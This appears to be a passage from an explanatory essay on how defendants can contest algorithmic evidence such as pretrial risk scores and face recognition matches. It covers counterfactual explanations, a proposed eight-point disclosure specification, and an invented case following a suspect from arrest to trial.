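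Police may reasonably fear that smugglers will change their routes if they learn which journeys attract attention. This concern is much weaker for risk scores, because people cannot change their age or past convictions to improve their score. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* reports that Garrett and Rudin accept that national security may sometimes justify a black box, but the government would have to prove that it does. In an ordinary prosecution, a judge could let a defence expert examine a travel profile without making it public.

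Some outputs cost much more to check than others. A lawyer can check a points score in minutes, but preparing 300 DNA mixtures requires a laboratory. Judges sometimes refuse to pay for an expert when a defendant can't afford one, so a right to test software could be worthless to poor defendants, who need it most. A public testing centre could share equipment and sample data between cases, though each defence team would still need someone to choose the right tests. A ban would avoid these costs but would also take away software that defendants might use to clear themselves.

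### Human reasons are opaque too

Judges and officers do not always know what influenced their decisions, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. *From understanding to justifying* points out that courts believe human experts mainly because they have demonstrated expertise and impartiality. If a tested network makes fewer mistakes than a human examiner, excluding it only because it is opaque could lead to more wrong results.

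Rane replies that both people and machines make mistakes, but AI can behave in ways far outside the range expected of a human decision-maker. A similarity score also comes without reasons, whereas a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can reject as inadequate, even if nobody knows whether they were the judge's real motives.

An expert can rerun a program with one fact changed and see whether the output changes, which is impossible with a judge's decision. Software could therefore be easier to contest than a human decision. However, the expert needs the version of the program that produced the output and all the inputs, and police and vendors often do not keep or share them.

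### What a counterfactual leaves out

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes an early version of the counterfactual explanations that Bordt and colleagues favoured. The method calculates how much someone's details would have to change to get a different result, such as being approved for a loan instead of refused.

The New Mexico formula is simple enough to show what such an explanation can and cannot do. It scores the risk that someone will commit a new crime while awaiting trial:

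| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Earlier sentence of imprisonment | 2 |

Suppose a court treats 6 points or more as high risk (an invented cut-off). A 21-year-old has missed one court date, and his record includes a prison sentence for a violent felony. He scores 7, but the felony conviction belongs to another man with the same name.

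| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the felony conviction | 6 | High |
| Remove everything that came from the conviction | 3 | Not high |
| Remove the missed court date | 6 | High |
| Change his age to 23 | 5 | Not high |

All four rows are correct, but only the second helps the defendant. Learning from the court that he would not have been high-risk at 23 gives him nothing to dispute. If an official removes only the felony entry, the defendant may conclude that correcting his record is pointless, even though the same mistake also added points for violence and imprisonment.

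Even a complete set of these results would not show whether a pending charge should count three times as much as a felony conviction, or whether 6 is a sensible cut-off. A judge might also assume that the current charge raises the score, although the formula does not include it. Anyone who calculates the counterfactuals from the published formula instead of running the program will miss any error in the software.

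Evidence on whether such explanations lead people to object is mixed. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which explanations made participants feel better informed but did not by themselves lead them to question the decision process. In another, counterfactuals revealed inconsistencies that led people to challenge the system. The second finding is a good reason to let a defendant try several changes instead of giving him one chosen by the vendor.

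### What officers, judges and suspects need

Different people need different explanations. Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol, the EU's police agency, show in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* how a heat map can help developers investigate why software mistook a banana for a handgun. An officer has to decide whether to act, and may accept an explanation because it looks impressive or confirms an existing suspicion. They recommend giving officers simple explanations, in ordinary language where possible, with only one numerical measure.

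*Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) found that Dutch police employees, when discussing a program that classifies text, cared more about whether an explanation was useful and easy to use than about interpretability. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* describes the aim as appropriate reliance, meaning that officers neither stubbornly reject recommendations nor complacently accept them.

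To contest an output, a defence lawyer needs to know the system's assumptions, settings and limits as well as the number it produces. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, three American defence lawyers supported forensic algorithms in theory but worried that commercial secrecy hid this information. The sample is tiny, but Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted much the same information about TrueAllele.

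A judge needs to know how well a system works in general and what it did in the case at hand. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a tool for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict outcomes but gives only a general explanation of how it does so. That kind of explanation would not help the man with someone else's conviction on his record.

Metikoš and van Domselaar also discuss why people should be able to contest AI. If the only purpose is to correct wrong results, a court need not hear the 21-year-old's objection to the missed court date on his record, because he would still be rated high risk without it. If courts also owe people respect, he should be able to dispute it anyway. The second view seems better in a criminal case, where a false entry can carry over to a person's next hearing.

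Zocholl and colleagues argue that explanations are most valuable to people a system misidentifies, and have little value for a fugitive it identifies correctly. That is probably true, but police do not know who is innocent when someone asks for an explanation, so they would have to give one to both the innocent and the guilty.

Some problems can't be detected from a single case. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a French system that flags about 100,000 of 13 million households a year for welfare investigations, and distinguished individual from collective challenges. One family can correct its recorded income, but testing the claim that the system discriminates against marginalised groups would require results from many families. Defence lawyers would similarly need to compare results across clients.

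Metikoš argues in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* that a right to an explanation after the event comes too late. By then, developers have already decided which facts about a person matter and may have built something that nobody can explain. He wants *contestation by design*: technical and organisational measures, taken before and during development, that let people challenge the results. Axon's Draft One shows why such measures are needed, because no court can order the company to produce an original AI draft that the program never saved.

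### A specification

The specification below combines these arguments with lessons from failures such as FST and OxRec. No court or legislature has adopted it. It would apply whenever police, prosecutors or courts use a system's output against someone, even if only as an investigative lead.

1. **Declared purpose and target.** The agency states what the system measures or predicts, for whom and for which decisions. Garrett and Rudin report that Broward County apparently used a COMPAS score designed for parole to assess people before trial, and did so for years. A lawyer needs a clear declaration to spot this kind of misuse.
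2. **Exact version.** The agency records the version and a digital fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. Otherwise, a validation study may describe different software, as happened with FST.
3. **Case record.** The agency keeps the inputs, settings, output and rejected alternatives, including other candidates from a face search. The defence can then look for a wrong entry or another suspect.
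4. **A runnable copy.** The defence can rerun the system with different inputs, under supervision if it contains other people's data. This would reveal errors such as OxRec's swapped formulas. If a result differs from the stated method, an expert can inspect the code to find out why.
5. **Error rates under similar conditions.** The prosecution provides tests that resemble the case, and the defence can add its own. An average from easy cases says little about a blurred photograph or a damaged DNA sample.
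6. **Proof that any explanation is faithful.** Anyone who offers an explanation must use it to predict how the output will change, then run the system to check. The tests must include borderline cases, because Garrett and Rudin warn that explanations tend to be wrong there.
7. **Notice of use.** Police tell the defendant about the system early enough to test it. Washington State already requires timely notice before trial when an agency has used face recognition on a defendant. People who do not know about a search cannot ask for its records.
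8. **A consequence for missing items.** The prosecution cannot rely on the output unless it shows that the missing item could not have mattered. Without this rule, an agency could benefit from keeping poor records. The prosecution could still use a fingerprint found through a face search, but a witness who picked the software's candidate from a line-up would need some other basis for recognising him.

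For risk scores and other tabular predictions, it makes sense to add Garrett and Rudin's default of using readable models, because they make most of these checks easier. An agency that wants an opaque model should first show that it predicts substantially better. For face images and other raw data, courts will have to depend mainly on testing. If an agency cannot meet the specification at all for a system, Rane seems right that the system should not be used against anyone.

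A system could meet every requirement and still be a bad idea. The rule that flags every 19-year-old man, for example, would easily meet them all. In *Opening the Black Box*, Eaglin warns against focusing too narrowly on reforming particular technologies, and the experts in Schmude and colleagues' study thought explanations and appeals could not fix a flawed policy. A legislature still has to decide whether courts should use such predictions.

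### An invented case from arrest to trial

A man robs a pharmacy, and a detective uses a picture from a ceiling camera to search a database of two million faces. Daniel Reeve, 21, ranks third with a similarity score of 0.71. The detective rules out the first candidate, who was in prison, and ignores the second because he lives three hours away. The pharmacist then picks Reeve from a line-up.

Under the specification, the detective's warrant application must disclose the search, the ranking and the system's declared limits. The manual requires a face at least 60 pixels wide, and the face in this search is 25 pixels wide. The judge refuses the warrant. Police then obtain records placing Reeve's phone within 300 metres of the pharmacy at the time, and a second application succeeds because probable cause is a low standard. Reeve learns about the face search when he is charged.

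At the bail hearing, a program using the points formula gives Reeve a score of 7. His lawyer checks the inputs and finds a violent felony that belongs to another Daniel Reeve. She removes every entry based on it. When she reruns the program, it gives a score of 3, and the judge releases him.

Before trial, a defence expert tests the preserved version of the face recognition software. He blurs photographs of 400 known people to match the robbery picture, removes those people from the database and searches for each of them. In 120 of the searches, at least one stranger equals or exceeds Reeve's score of 0.71. So a match as strong as Reeve's would appear in about 30 per cent of such searches even if the robber was not in the database. The prosecutor objects that the test pictures are too blurred and repeats the test with sharper ones, but still gets 22 per cent. The vendor offers a heat map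 that highlights Reeve's eyes, but the judge keeps it from the jury because the vendor has never tested whether the map predicts changes in the score.

The case record shows that someone sharpened the robbery picture before the search, but the agency did not keep the edited version. When the expert sharpens the original in several common ways, Reeve's rank ranges from third to sixtieth. The prosecutor cannot show that the missing version is unimportant, so she cannot use the face match as evidence.

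The prosecutor may also lose the line-up identification, depending on whether the pharmacist already knew Reeve. If the pharmacist told police before the search that the robber was a regular customer who collected insulin on Fridays, and Reeve is that customer, the jury can hear her identify him. If she had never seen him before the robbery, the prosecutor has only the phone records, which are weak evidence because Reeve lives 200 metres from the pharmacy.
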